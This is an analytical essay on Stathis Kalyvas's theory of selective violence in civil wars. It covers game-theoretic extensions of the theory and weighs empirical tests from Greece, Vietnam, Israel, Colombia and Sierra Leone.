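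Killing can deter defection even when many of the victims are innocent, because loyal people usually far outnumber defectors. Suppose soldiers in zone 2 shoot all sixteen people the villagers named, and nine of them are innocent. If a defector had a 50 percent chance of being killed and a loyal villager about 5 percent, defecting was still about ten times as dangerous as staying loyal.

The IRA's record was much worse than that. If only one of the sixteen victims were a defector, the risk would be about 7 percent for defectors and 8 percent for everyone else. Defecting would be slightly safer than staying loyal, so the killings could deter people only if they believed that defecting was riskier.

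Kalyvas gives three conditions under which people will believe that an inaccurate campaign is selective. First, the armed actor needs local agents, whose presence suggests that it is well informed. Peru's Shining Path guerrillas told people that the party had a thousand eyes and a thousand ears. Second, those agents have to prevent blatant mistakes, such as killing someone the whole village knows is a loyal supporter. Third, defection has to be secret, so that neighbours can't tell whether a victim was guilty. An Algerian recalled that people were surprised to hear that the rebels had executed certain neighbours as traitors, but concluded that the victims must have been traitors because the rebels had killed them.

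A campaign can fail to meet these conditions. A village chief in Vietnam said that officials had arrested and tortured so many people on false charges that others joined the Viet Cong for safety, despite disliking the group. In one Guatemalan town, the army's agents faked battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls to keep the army's backing for their extortion racket.

But Kalyvas doesn't say how many mistakes it takes for violence to stop looking selective. A researcher could therefore infer that a campaign looked selective if it deterred people and didn't if it backfired. To avoid this circularity, the researcher would need to find out what villagers believed about the victims before looking at how the villagers behaved.

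### Rival predictions

Kalyvas expects little violence at parity, but four other theories imply that it peaks there. Arendt's view and the security dilemma imply this because both sides are vulnerable at parity. The Hobbesian argument is that people take revenge when no authority restrains them, which should happen most where authority is most divided. If violence comes from political polarisation, it should also peak at parity, assuming that divided control reflects a divided population.

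Little selective killing at parity would therefore count against all of these theories, at least as explanations of that kind of violence, while a lot would count against Kalyvas without showing which of his rivals was right. A map that combines zones 2, 3 and 4 into a single "contested" category is too coarse to distinguish between the theories, because every theory mentioned here predicts more killing in that category than outside it.

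In 2012, Kalyvas discussed a broader Hobbesian view, in which people have an innate tendency to violence that emerges unless organisations curb it. He complained that its supporters often make blanket statements that are hard to disprove. We can't use such statements to predict which of two neighbouring villages will have more killings.

### Secure regimes that kill on a vast scale

An obvious objection to Hypothesis 2 is that some of the worst killing in history took place under governments with no armed rival at home. In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006) report from secret police records that Soviet tribunals outside the normal courts had 715,272 people executed and sent 928,892 to camps in 1930–32 and 1937–38, together about 1.5 percent of the adult population. Moscow set regional quotas, and in July 1937 Stalin gave local party secretaries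 five days to report how many people they would shoot and deport.

Kalyvas replies that state terror and civil war violence are different phenomena. A regime that uses state terror and an armed actor in a civil war both want to govern the people they threaten, but people under state terror have no organised alternative to turn to. In a civil war, they may be able to join the other side, so an armed actor has to consider how they will react. A man in Mozambique made the same point to an anthropologist, saying that when there is only one force it can do as it pleases, but when there are two, each has to behave more responsibly. Kalyvas also cites Arendt's view that totalitarian terror begins only after the regime has destroyed its opposition.

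Comparing *b* and *v* helps explain the difference. Total control makes killing less useful for deterring defection, but it also means that killing has few consequences for the armed actor, because the victims' families have nowhere to go. A government that wants to kill for some other reason will meet little resistance.

Gregory and colleagues explain Stalin's repression with a model in which a dictator eliminates people when the share of enemies in the population seems high enough to threaten the regime. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011) concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. If only one arrest in ten catches an enemy, a dictator who wants to remove 1,000 enemies has to arrest 10,000 people. In Kalyvas's model, an armed actor with equally poor information holds back at parity, because the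 friends and relatives of the 9,000 who are not enemies could join its rival.

Kalyvas's distinction follows from the presence or absence of a rival, which is central to his theory, so it isn't just a convenient way to exclude awkward cases. The Soviet terror of 1937–38 doesn't refute his claims about civil war.

But the distinction is less clear inside zone 1. People there live under a single armed actor and can't easily reach its rival, so their situation is roughly that of people under state terror. One possible difference is that they may still flee or the rival may return, but Kalyvas's model leaves this out because it assumes that people act on the present level of control where they live.

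The model therefore supports a narrower version of Hypothesis 2, in which an actor with total control doesn't need to kill to deter defection. Armed actors also kill for other reasons. In Barrancabermeja, for example, the Colombian paramilitaries killed people in areas they controlled partly to protect their rackets and enforce their rules of conduct. In 2012, Kalyvas accepted that future versions of the model could drop the assumption that violence serves only to deter defection. Until then, a researcher who finds many killings in a zone 1 village can't dismiss them as state terror without separate evidence of the killers' purpose, such as a quota or a list of names from before the war.

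## When armed groups choose how much control to hold

In *A Theory of Irregular War I* and the chapters that follow it, Kalyvas assumes that military strength and geography largely determine who controls a village before anyone decides whom to kill there. But commanders can partly choose how much control to hold. An army can fight for a whole village, abandon it, or tolerate guerrillas who visit at night. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) model this choice in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*. They argue that the choice changes both when civilians die and what researchers can infer from data on control and killing.

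Armed actors often settle control without a battle. Kikuta and colleagues cite event data from Africa for 2019 to 2023 in which 34 percent of territorial transfers were nonviolent. Some enemies cooperate more openly. In Bosnia, United Nations peacekeepers intercepted a call in which a Muslim commander and a Serb commander discussed the price of having the Serbs shell the Croats. In Sierra Leone, government troops withdrew from towns and left weapons behind for the rebels, who took the townspeople's cash and moved on. The troops then returned and looted the towns themselves.

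### A shorter version of Kalyvas's model

Before adding this choice, Kikuta and colleagues reduce Kalyvas's theory to a game between one armed actor and one potential defector. Suppose an army holds part of the control over Vrysi, and a villager is thinking of helping the guerrillas. The game uses four quantities:

- *α* is the army's control, from 0 to 1. Full control is worth 1 to the army.
- *r* is the villager's reward for defecting successfully, on a scale where being killed costs 1.
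- *s* is the army's loss if the defection succeeds.
- *c* is the army's extra penalty for killing an innocent person, such as the anger it causes.

If the villager defects, the army learns that somebody has defected and picks a suspect. The suspect is the real defector with probability *α*, which is higher when the army has more control and therefore better information. The army can then kill the suspect or let them go.

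Letting the suspect go costs the army *s*. Killing the right person costs nothing, while killing the wrong one costs *s* + *c*, because the real defector gets away. The expected cost of killing is therefore (1 − *α*)(*s* + *c*), and the army kills if this is less than *s*. Rearranging gives the lower threshold:

*α* > *c*/(*s* + *c*).

The villager anticipates this. If the army is going to kill its suspect, Kalyvas's defection calculus applies, with *α* as the chance of capture, *r* as the gain and 1 as the cost. Its break-even risk is the upper threshold, and the villager defects if

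*α* ≤ *r*/(1 + *r*).

Below the lower threshold, the villager defects and the army lets its suspect go. Above the upper one, the army would kill, so the villager stays loyal and nobody dies. Killing happens only between the two thresholds, and there is a gap between them only if *c* is less than *sr*.

### When parity is peaceful

Suppose that *s* is 0.3, *c* is 0.6 and *r* is 4. The lower threshold is then 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and the upper is 4/5, or 0.80. When the army has 75 percent of control, its expected loss is 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23, if it kills the suspect and 0.3 if it lets the suspect go, so it kills. At 50 percent, the expected loss from killing rises to 0.45, so the army lets the suspect go.

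If the guerrillas face the same values, they kill where they have 67 to 80 percent of control and the army has the other 20 to 33 percent. Neither side kills in the middle, which produces Kalyvas's original pattern of two peaks of violence with a lull between them.

Now suppose *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, with *r* still 4. The army kills where its control is between 0.29 and 0.80, and the guerrillas kill where the army's control is between 0.20 and 0.71. Both sides kill where the army's control is between 0.29 and 0.71, so the most evenly contested villages are among the most dangerous.

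| *s* | *c* | *r* | Range of control where the army kills | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | Peaceful |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.29 to 0.80 | Both sides kill |

If *r* is at least 1, the upper threshold is at least one half, so the villager defects at parity even if the army is ready to kill. Parity can then be peaceful only if the lower threshold is also at least one half. This requires *c* to be at least as large as *s*, meaning that killing an innocent person must hurt the army at least as much as a successful defection does.

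If *r* is below 1, neither side kills where control is evenly split, but any killing happens where the killer has less than half of the control, the reverse of what Kalyvas predicts. Kikuta and colleagues write that applying the model to both sides reproduces his five zones, but they require only that *c* be less than *sr*, a condition the second example easily meets.

The discrepancy arises because the short model leaves out denunciation. In the model, an army at parity picks the right suspect half the time. Kalyvas expects neighbours at parity to keep quiet, which would make the army's information much worse. If the chance of identifying a defector were *α*³ instead of *α*, it would be 12.5 percent at parity. The army in the second example would then kill where its control was between 0.66 and 0.93, and parity would be peaceful again. A lull at parity therefore requires either a high penalty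 for killing innocent people or very poor information.

A related model also implies that contested places can be calm or violent. In *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, Zhukov (2026) argues that an armed actor escalates if its violence is selective enough to make civilians comply. It may also escalate if it can manage without their help through, for example, foreign backing or income from natural resources. If neither side meets either condition, both hold back. If both sides meet at least one, both escalate, and if only one side does, the violence is one-sided.

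### Fighting to avoid half-control

Kikuta and colleagues combine their short model with a 1995 model of war by the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two sides have equal chances of winning a village worth 1, and a battle would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any deal that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6. In Fearon's approach, they fight only if something prevents such a deal, such as hidden information about each side's strength or promises that the other side can't trust.

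This reasoning assumes that two sides can divide territory without loss, but a village has residents who may defect. In the combined model, the guerrillas arrive at a village that the army holds, and the army offers to share control. If the guerrillas accept, the army keeps a share *x* and has to deal with defectors under partial control, as in the short model. If they refuse, the two sides fight and the winner takes the whole village. A successful defection now transfers *s* from the army to the guerrillas.

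This example uses values from one of the paper's illustrations, where *s* is 0.4, *r* is 2 and a battle lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose the army has an even chance of winning. If the guerrillas win, they get the village and the benefit of defection, so a battle is worth 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.1, or 0.6, to them. It is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.2, to the army.

The best deal the army can get while still punishing defectors gives it 57 percent of control. The value of that deal depends on *c*:

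- If *c* is 0.25, sharing is worth 0.57 − 0.43 × 0.65, or about 0.29. This is better than fighting, so the army shares the village and kills suspected defectors.
- If *c* is 0.5, sharing is worth 0.57 − 0.43 × 0.9, or about 0.19. This is slightly worse than fighting, so the army fights. (It could also accept a slightly smaller share and leave defectors alone, but that would be worth only 0.16.)

Sharing wastes *c* whenever the army kills the wrong person, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. A battle wastes both sides' fighting costs, which total 0.2 in this example. The loss from defection doesn't affect the choice, because the guerrillas gain whatever the army loses. The army therefore fights if *c*(1 − *x*) is greater than 0.2. With *c* at 0.5, the expected waste from sharing is 0.21, so the army fights. With *c* at 0.25, it is 0.11, so the army shares. Kikuta and colleagues call the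 waste from sharing a "cost of peace". It can cause a battle even if both sides know each other's strength and would keep their promises.

Sanctions against an army that kills civilians may therefore lead it to start battles instead. Discouraging battles can likewise lead armed groups to kill civilians. Kikuta and colleagues point to Colombia, where a ceasefire reduced fighting between armed groups but may have allowed them to kill civilians.

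Military strength has a less predictable effect. If *c* is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the outcome changes several times as the army's chance of winning rises:

| Army's chance of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 47% | The army accepts 56% of control or less and leaves defectors alone |
| 47–53% | Battle |
| 53–62% | Shared control, with killing |
| 62–69% | Battle |
| Above 69% | The army keeps at least two-thirds of control, and nobody defects |

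A stronger army has more to gain from a battle, but it can also demand a larger share of control, so it kills the wrong person less often. Either effect can be larger. The army's share stops growing for a while at two-thirds, because a larger share would deter defection and the guerrillas would lose the defectors' help. Fighting then becomes more attractive again.

### Binh Nghia

Kikuta and colleagues use the South Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia as an example of shared control. In their account, a government militia ruled by day and the Viet Cong collected taxes at night. They quote the Marine officer F. J. West, who wrote that the two sides had "certain rules to their war", which lasted only as long as they suited both.

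West (1967), in *Fast Rifles*, described the village in the summer of 1966. The militia, 28 men with very low morale, stayed in their fort while guerrillas came and went at night to collect taxes and rice and to visit their families. The opening chapter of West's later book *The Village* (2003), reproduced on its Barnes & Noble page, adds that families on both sides were safe from attack, and that anyone who harmed an enemy's relatives could expect far worse to happen to their own.

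Binh Nghia is good evidence that enemies can share a village, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model. West thought the Viet Cong obviously controlled the village that summer, so it was closer to zone 4 than to parity. Mutual fear protected the families, but the model can't represent this because only one side in it polices civilians. Kikuta and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suspect that letting both sides police civilians would make battles more common. Judging by Binh Nghia, it could also make sharing a village safer.

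The sharing broke down after twelve American Marines joined the militia in June 1966. The combined force went out every night to ambush guerrillas and clashed with them about eleven times a week that summer. Over six months, six Marines, seven militiamen and 48 Viet Cong died. West reported that the firefights, more than a hundred of them, accidentally killed only two villagers. By 1967, local officials estimated that fewer than twelve active guerrillas remained.

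This fits the model well, because the Marines improved the government's chances in battle and the government side stopped tolerating half-control. But West was writing about a Marine programme in the Marines' own magazine, and his figure for villagers covers accidents rather than deliberate killings. In the model, a single battle settles who has control, whereas this victory depended on the Marines' presence. According to Warbird Forum's *The Only War We've Got*, a review of West's book, the village went back to the Viet Cong after the Marines left, and the government pacified it only later.

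### From ceasefire to war in Sri Lanka

Kikuta and colleagues use Sri Lanka as a longer example of the choice between sharing and fighting. In 2002, the government signed a ceasefire with the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), a Tamil separatist group. The ceasefire let LTTE members visit government-held areas. In August 2005, LTTE gunmen killed the foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, with the help of a neighbour's gardener whom the group had threatened.

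The government found it very hard to identify such helpers. In April 2006, after a woman carried out a suicide attack on the army commander, the government arrested 97 Tamils. Kikuta and colleagues argue that it returned to war that August because mass arrests were costly and ineffective. It won full control in May 2009.

This reading is plausible, but the government may also have fought because the LTTE had become weaker. A faction had broken away in 2004, and the tsunami that December hit the group's strongholds hard. Kikuta and colleagues reply that the government waited nearly two years before attacking. But the hardliner Mahinda Rajapaksa became president only in 2005, which could explain much of the delay. The model also treats battles and violence against civilians as alternatives, although its creators acknowledge that the two often occur together.

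### Selection bias

If armed actors choose how much control to hold, villages under shared control will differ from other villages in ways that also affect killing. An army will probably be more willing to share control of a village where it expects violence against civilians to work well. A simple comparison of villages would then overstate the effect of shared control, because some of the killing resulted from the army's advantages in those villages.

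Suppose an army faces 200 villages and has good informants in half of them. If it shared control, it would kill in 60 percent of the villages with good informants and 20 percent of the others. With full control, it would kill in none. It decides to share control of 80 villages with good informants and 20 without, and it wins full control of the rest in battle.

If the army had shared all 200 villages, it would have killed in 80 of them, so sharing raises the chance of killing by 40 percentage points. A researcher who doesn't know about the informants would find killings in 52 of the 100 shared villages and none of the rest, and would overestimate the effect at 52 points. Comparing villages with similar informants would remove the error.

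Kikuta and colleagues predict that the estimated effect of intermediate control should approach zero once researchers adjust for how effective violence is compared with battle. The effect should probably shrink, but nothing in their model implies that it would disappear. In the first example above, raising control from 75 to 90 percent is enough to stop the killing. The bias might also sometimes be downward. A weak army that would lose more than it gains by killing may share control and leave defectors alone, and a sample with many such armies could understate the effect.

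To see how much the bias might matter, Kikuta and colleagues reanalysed data from Kalyvas and Kocher's 2009 study, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*. The data don't include how effective violence was in each hamlet, so Kikuta's team calculated how strong this missing factor would have to be to change the result. If it were as closely related to Viet Cong killings as contested control was, they could no longer be confident that these killings were most common under incomplete Viet Cong control. The original result may still be right, because nobody knows how strong the missing factor was.

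### Research designs that could avoid the bias

The most direct solution is to measure how well violence would have worked in each village, for example by counting the army's informants there before the army decided whether to share control. Researchers could then compare villages where violence would have worked about equally well. But if the measure is poor, some of the bias will remain.

Another approach is to find places where something other than the commanders' choice determined control. Dell and Querubin used this kind of design to study American bombing in Vietnam. The computer that scored hamlet security rounded each score to the nearest whole number, and Air Force planners saw only the rounded scores. A hamlet at 3.49 was almost identical to one at 3.51, but the computer rounded the first down to 3, which made it substantially more likely to be bombed. Any later difference between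 such hamlets was therefore probably due to the bombing. Kikuta and colleagues know of no study that has used a cutoff like this to estimate how control affects killing.

Researchers can also use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by influencing control. In a 2024 study of Zimbabwe, Liu used distance from Mozambique, which had sponsored the rebels, to estimate how rebel control affected people's later participation in politics. The rebels didn't choose the border's location, but those near it may also have been better armed. Kikuta and colleagues found that if such other effects of distance made up 30 percent of Liu's estimate, the estimated effect of control would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

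Many of the obvious candidates for a study of killing, including mountains, roads and garrisons, have the same problem. They affect control, but also military strength, and therefore whether an armed actor would do better by fighting or by killing suspected defectors.

A ceasefire might offer a better test. Suppose mediators used a ruler to draw a strip across a map and let both sides enter the villages inside it, while only one side could enter those just outside. Villages just inside and just outside the strip would be similar in most other ways, so a researcher could compare killings in the two groups. The researcher would have to classify villages by the original map, because commanders might later trade or abandon some of them.

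## Whether killings follow the predicted curve

According to the five-zone model, the government's selective killings should peak in zone 2 and the insurgents' in zone 4, with few at parity or under total control. To test this, a researcher has to compare the zone where each side's killings should peak with the zones next to it, because comparing it with the average of all other zones can mislead. Suppose each zone has the same number of villages, and insurgents kill selectively in 10 percent of villages in zone 4, 8 percent at parity and none elsewhere. The rate in zone 4 is then five times the 2 percent average for the other zones, which seems to support the model. But the rate at parity is nearly as high as in zone 4, when the model predicts it should be low.

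### The Argolid, 1943–44

Kalyvas reports his own test in *Empirics II*, a chapter of the 2006 book. Laia Balcells, who reviewed the book in Spanish, counts 62 localities in the sample, one more than the number of villages in Kalyvas's appendix. Kalyvas coded each locality for four periods between September 1943 and October 1944, for a total of 248 observations, and used linear and logistic regressions to estimate how selective killing varied by zone.

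The results broadly supported the theory. Incumbents were more violent in zone 2 and insurgents in zone 4. Farms across the region were similar in size, so differences in land ownership are unlikely to explain the pattern. Balcells adds that the area was overwhelmingly rural and full of local factions, and that the pattern of violence might have been different in a city.

In some villages the model predicted killings that didn't happen. Kalyvas suggests that avoiding violence in a dangerous period can create a norm of reciprocity, so that people go on sparing one another later, even when they would benefit from denouncing someone. In Ermioni, for example, prisoners whom the town had freed later interceded with the returning rebels. Other villages had more killings than the model predicted, and Kalyvas attributes some of the excess to revenge. Control still mattered in these cases, because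 people mostly took revenge where the risk of retaliation was low.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither is part of the model, and Kalyvas proposed them after seeing the results. Researchers could test the reciprocity explanation by checking whether villages that had no killings in one period were safer in the next than other villages in the same zone. A positive result would still leave some doubt, since villages with fewer grudges would show the same pattern.

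These explanations also imply that events in a village in one period affected events there in the next, so the 248 observations are not independent. If every village had behaved the same way in all four periods, the 248 observations would contain no more information than 62.

Kalyvas had finished the Argolid study by the time he began fieldwork in northern Greece in 2000, and he first published the general theory after that. The Argolid findings therefore probably helped shape the theory, which makes them a weaker test of it than evidence from a war he had not yet studied.

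Kalyvas tried two extensions within Greece. One used secondary sources to compare the occupation with the later phase of the civil war, when the Greek government was the incumbent. The Germans had little interest in holding the mountains, but the government wanted to hold them. Contested villages and killings should therefore have been at higher altitudes in the later phase. The altitude of the violence did change as he expected. Balcells considers this test questionable because nobody measured control directly. Heavier fighting in the mountains could also have produced more killing there for reasons unrelated to denunciation.

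The other extension was a study of Almopia, an ethnically divided region in the north that otherwise resembled the Argolid in many ways. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, a report to the foundation that paid for the fieldwork, Kalyvas describes violence there as considerably less widespread than in the Argolid. He found little independent effect of ethnicity. If anything, the ethnic divide seemed to deter violence where control was contested. He attributes the lower violence mainly to military conditions, including the incumbents' ability to move people out of the mountains and close to well-defended towns. That fits the model reasonably well, since such moves take people out of the zones where the model predicts killing. But the two regions differed in several military respects, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

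### Vietnam's hamlets

Kalyvas and Kocher had far more data for their 2009 study, which the American military had collected for its own purposes. Their sample covers 12,532 hamlets every month from July to December 1969, and the five levels of control come from the Hamlet Evaluation System. Kalyvas reported in 2012 that selective violence by the Viet Cong was much more common in hamlets they predominantly controlled (zone 4) than in hamlets at any other level. Zone 4 therefore had more of this violence than both of its neighbours, parity and full Viet Cong control, as the model predicts. Government and American forces bombed and shelled hamlets under full Viet Cong control most heavily.

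The measure of Viet Cong violence has only three levels, and fewer than 0.5 percent of the observations are at the highest, so the study shows where selective violence occurred more than how many people it killed. The ratings of control may also partly reflect the killings. If advisers who heard of a Viet Cong assassination in a hamlet at parity tended to rate the hamlet zone 4, the data would show a peak in zone 4 and a lull at parity even if the true rates of killing were the same in both.

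The selection bias that Kikuta and colleagues describe is another weakness. A missing factor could undermine the finding that Viet Cong killings peak in zone 4 if it were as closely related to them as parity is. If parity has as little to do with killing as Kalyvas expects, even a weakly related factor would meet that condition.

These results are also limited to selective violence by one side. The model predicts that the government should kill selectively in zone 2 as well, but evidence from the same war is against this. In an unpublished 2012 paper that Kalyvas reviews, Rex Douglass found that the government's selective violence fell disproportionately on contested and partly rebel-controlled areas, where people should have been afraid to inform. Yet the government obtained intelligence there, and communities that supplied more of it suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate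 violence.

Douglass suggests that the threat of random violence made people talk. A villager who expects the army to shell the whole hamlet unless somebody gives it names may decide that informing is safer. Kalyvas mentions other possible sources of information, including interrogations and enemy defectors, which a rich government can exploit without waiting for volunteers. He adds that because the war was so long and control changed hands so often, detailed information may have spread well beyond the places where one side ruled.

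The result also depends on whether a study counts arrests as selective violence. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, examined the Phoenix Program's database of suspected Viet Cong agents. Of the 49,756 people listed as "neutralized", the government had captured 45 percent and killed 31 percent, and 24 percent had defected. A government that can safely send policemen may arrest people whom it would otherwise have to shoot. In an invented example, the government acts on 100 names in zone 2, arresting 90 and killing 10. In zone 4 it acts on 30 names, arresting 5 and killing 25. A study that counted only deaths would find that the government's selective violence peaks in zone 4, while a study that also counted arrests would find the peak in zone 2, where Kalyvas expects it.

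The deaths in this database are a doubtful measure of selective killing. Douglass found that 65 percent of the entries came from worksheets for people whom the government had already killed or captured, or who had defected. Some were victims of other forces' operations, and the programme's staff reported them afterwards. Soldiers may therefore have killed some people on the list without knowing who they were.

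### Israel, the West Bank and Gaza

Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi (2011) tested the model on data about Israeli and Palestinian violence from 1987 to 2005. When they combined the killings by all sides, selective violence was more frequent and more intense in areas under dominant but incomplete control, as the model predicts. When they separated the killings by zone and perpetrator, only the Palestinian violence still fitted. Israel used selective violence more often where Palestinian factions had greater control, and less where its own control was dominant but incomplete. In areas of mixed control, selective violence was moderate and mostly committed by Israel.

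An invented example shows how the combined figures can support the model when one side's behaviour contradicts it:

| Zone | Killings by the government | Killings by insurgents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The killings appear to fit the predicted curve only if we ignore who committed them. The two dominant zones average 9.5 killings, compared with 6 at parity and 2 under total control, but the government killed five times as many people in zone 4, where it was weak, as in zone 2, where it was dominant.

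Bhavnani and colleagues attribute the Israeli pattern to the quality of Israel's information. They also built a computer simulation to see which of the model's assumptions could be responsible. Kalyvas's model assumes two sides of roughly comparable power. According to his 2012 review, making one side much stronger and splitting its opponents into rival factions, as Fatah and Hamas were, changes the distribution of violence. The stronger side can then get information, and kill selectively, in areas its enemies largely control.

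The simulation shows that these two changes are enough to produce the Israeli pattern, but it doesn't show that they actually caused it. Predicting the pattern in advance from Israel's advantage in power would be stronger evidence than adjusting the assumptions after seeing the data. Still, Douglass found much the same thing in Vietnam, where the incumbents also had overwhelming resources, which makes the explanation more credible.

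### Colombia

Gonzalo Vargas collected data on territorial control and selective violence in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where paramilitaries took several neighbourhoods from two guerrilla groups, the ELN and the FARC. The paramilitaries, who fought on the incumbent side, were relatively selective in areas they controlled or nearly controlled, as expected. They also managed to kill selectively in areas that the guerrillas nearly controlled. The guerrillas' violence was selective in some places where they had little control, and in others where control was almost evenly divided.

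Vargas found much less selective killing by the guerrillas than by the paramilitaries. One reason may be that the guerrillas relied more on kidnapping and seizing property, which homicide counts don't include. Another may be that the paramilitaries relied on guerrilla defectors for information and so had few civilian collaborators in guerrilla areas, which left the guerrillas with fewer people to kill. This is one city in an unusually urban war, but the case is useful because the predictions and the assumption about information they rest on both failed there.

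*Political Openness and Armed Conflict* (Galindo-Silva 2020) has a much stronger design for identifying causes, but it doesn't measure control directly. Colombian law sets the size of municipal councils by population thresholds, so towns just above and just below a threshold are similar except for the number of seats. A party with paramilitary links was 28.6 percentage points more likely to win representation when a council had two extra seats. The extra seats also made it 4.6 points less likely that any civilian would be killed in the conflict during the council's term, a large effect given that such killings occurred in only 14 percent of the terms in the sample. The reduction was in killings of four or fewer people at a time, and there was almost no effect on massacres.

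Galindo-Silva argues that council seats gave the paramilitaries more coercive power and deterred their enemies, and that this supports Kalyvas's prediction that selective violence is less likely where control is higher. But the left-wing guerrillas reduced their violence the most, and on this account they had lost ground. The result therefore fits Hypothesis 3, under which a weaker actor is less likely to kill selectively, better than Hypothesis 2, under which a stronger actor has less need to kill. The result also depends on inferring control from council seats. If extra seats had moved the paramilitaries only from parity to dominance, the model would predict a rise in their own selective killings.

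Data on who killed whom are incomplete throughout the Colombian war. In *Network Dynamics in the Colombian Armed Conflict*, Perdomo-Londoño, Sosa and Camargo-Díaz (2025) had records of 178,112 victims of selective killings between 1980 and 2007, but could match only 46,287 of them, or 26 percent, to a particular armed structure that existed at the time. Their maps of the groups' influence can't be used to test the curve because the maps are based on the violence itself.

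Missing information about who committed each killing could also distort a proper test. Suppose 40 people are killed in zone 4 villages and 40 in villages at parity. Investigators identify the killers in 60 percent of the zone 4 cases but only 20 percent of the parity cases, because either of the two groups active there could have been responsible. A researcher who drops the unidentified cases will count 24 killings in zone 4 and 8 at parity, and will wrongly conclude that fewer people were killed at parity.

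### Sierra Leone and comparisons across wars

Kalyvas did not design the model for wars like Sierra Leone's, in which government and rebels were about equally weak. In the master's thesis *Rebel Violence Against Civilians in Sierra Leone*, Grieco (2016) divided the war into nine periods of relatively stable control and compared them with data on attacks on civilians. The rebels used selective violence only very close to their bases, and weak control did not discourage them from attacking people indiscriminately.

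Humphreys and Weinstein had earlier studied the same war and found no evidence that violence depended on control. Grieco objects that they measured control by the number of troops in a whole chiefdom, which contains many villages. A rebel unit might visit one village daily and never reach another in the same chiefdom, so it would have a better chance of gathering names in the first. The objection is reasonable and applies to any study that uses large districts.

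Grieco also found that attacks became more likely and more intense when territory was changing hands. Jennifer Ziemke found that abuse of civilians in Angola rose as armed groups lost control. These results could mean that losing ground itself increases violence, perhaps because a retreating group wants to frighten people out of changing sides. But when insurgents start to lose a village, it also moves from zone 5 to zone 4, where the model predicts more killing anyway. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare zone 4 villages that the insurgents were losing with those they were gaining. If only the level of control matters, both sets of villages should have similar numbers of killings.

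Studies that compare whole armed groups test the curve less directly. In *How Armed Groups Fight*, de la Calle and Sanchez Cuenca (2015) examined 122 groups and found that those with territory fought guerrilla-style actions against the enemy, while those without any relied mainly on bombings. They found a similar contrast between the largest cities and the rest of the country. These findings support the general idea that control shapes what a group can do. But a group that holds territory may have some villages in zone 4 and others in zone 5, so the comparison can't show where its killings peak. The study also compares choices of tactics, including guerrilla attacks on army patrols, which aren't violence against civilians.

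Kikuta and colleagues cite these results and those of Stewart and Liou (2017), Welsh (2023) and Weber (2024) in calling for research designs that account for armed groups' choice of territory. They add that Welsh and Weber, like Kalyvas and Kocher, estimate the overall effect of control on violence and leave out the step in which neighbours inform. Liu's 2024 study of Zimbabwe doesn't test the curve, because its outcome is political participation.

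### Which studies observe denunciation

Kalyvas's explanation of the curve depends on neighbours denouncing each other in zones 2 and 4 and keeping quiet at parity. Most tests infer this behaviour from the killings. The Argolid study comes closest to observing it, because Kalyvas identified the people who had denounced the dead. One member of a rebel village committee told him, "If arrests took place, this meant that we were the denouncers."

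Many of the denouncers had quarrelled with their victims before the war over matters such as inheritance, love affairs or business, and some of these quarrels appear in court records. Yet the amount of prewar litigation in a village did not predict how much violence it suffered. Kalyvas's account implies this result if most villages had enough grudges and the level of control decided whether people could act on them. Litigation is an imperfect measure of grudges, though, because many quarrels never reach a court.

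Even these data cover only denunciations that ended in a death. If ten people in a village at parity informed on their neighbours and the army ignored them all, the data would show no victims and no denouncers, just as if nobody had informed. To observe the silence that Kalyvas predicts at parity, a researcher would need to compare records across zones, covering every accusation an armed actor received, including those it ignored.

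The Phoenix database contains some of the necessary information. Douglass describes a field for the source that identified a suspect, and locations down to the village, which researchers could combine with the hamlet ratings. The records also show how much information a single defector could provide. To Van Xiem, a Viet Cong official in the Mekong Delta who was unknown to the security forces, gave himself up in March 1971, citing hardship and the government's almost total control of the province. His interrogation report contained details of 52 other people, none of whose neighbours had to risk denouncing them.

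Unlike most of the other studies, Douglass's 2012 paper includes data on how much intelligence came from different communities, but intelligence isn't the same as denunciation by neighbours. Vargas found that defectors were the main source of information in Barrancabermeja. The relevant data therefore support the mechanism in the Argolid but count against it in Barrancabermeja, at least as the main source of names.

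### How well each prediction holds up

The table compares the four main predictions with the results of the five most direct tests. A dash means the results don't clearly address the prediction.

| Test | Peak under dominant control | Quiet at parity | Quiet under total control | Indiscriminate violence by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argolid | Yes, for both sides | Broadly yes | Broadly yes | – |
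| Vietnam (Kalyvas and Kocher) | Yes, for the Viet Cong | Yes, for the Viet Cong | Yes, for the Viet Cong | Yes, for the government |
| Vietnam (Douglass) | No, for the government | No, for the government | – | Indirect support |
| Israel, West Bank and Gaza | Yes for Palestinians, no for Israel | Partly; moderate violence, mainly by Israel | – | – |
| Barrancabermeja | Mixed | Doubtful | No, for the paramilitaries | Mixed |

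Hypothesis 4, that the dominant side does most of the selective killing where control is incomplete, has fairly good support for insurgents. It held for the Greek resistance, the Viet Cong and the Palestinian factions, in three very different wars. For incumbents, it held in the Argolid but not in Vietnam or Israel, and only partly in Barrancabermeja. In all the exceptions, incumbents or their allies had good sources besides frightened neighbours, such as interrogators and defectors. These cases are compatible with Kalyvas's broader claim that selective killing depends on information, but his claim that information depends on local control looks wrong for armed actors with such sources.

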